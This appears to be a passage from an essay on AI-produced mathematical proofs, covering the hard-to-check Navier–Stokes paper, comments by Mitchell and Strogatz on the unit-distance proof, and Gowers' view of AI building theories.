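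The Navier–Stokes paper shows the limits of that advantage. It is written in human mathematical language, and a patient expert could in principle check each line, but very few people can yet explain how the whole argument works. Much of the difficulty comes from length and poor explanation, which people can reduce. Victor Wang, who also co-wrote the *Remarks*, says that checking the unit-distance proof went smoothly because the finished argument was only a few pages long, and that busy mathematicians might have been less willing to check a longer one. A company that publishes hundreds of papers at once leaves most of the work of checking and clarifying them to others.

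In a conversation with the mathematician Steven Strogatz for Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell says of the unit-distance proof that bringing distant fields together can itself be creative. Strogatz also wonders whether a system that can draw on everything published will sometimes succeed by luck. Mitchell compares the OpenAI model to a program by Douglas Lenat, who also wrote AM. Lenat's program combined mathematical ideas and produced mostly junk, so a person had to pick out the good ones, whereas the OpenAI model picked out its own good idea and completed the proof. Neither Mitchell nor Strogatz knows how many wrong paths the model tried first.

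The results that specialists understand well solve problems people had already stated, using tools or substances already known. None of them introduced a concept as new as natural selection or Einstein's account of time. The Navier–Stokes proof might contain a new concept, but nobody understands it well enough to say. Gowers guesses that AI will soon become good at building theories and formulating definitions too.
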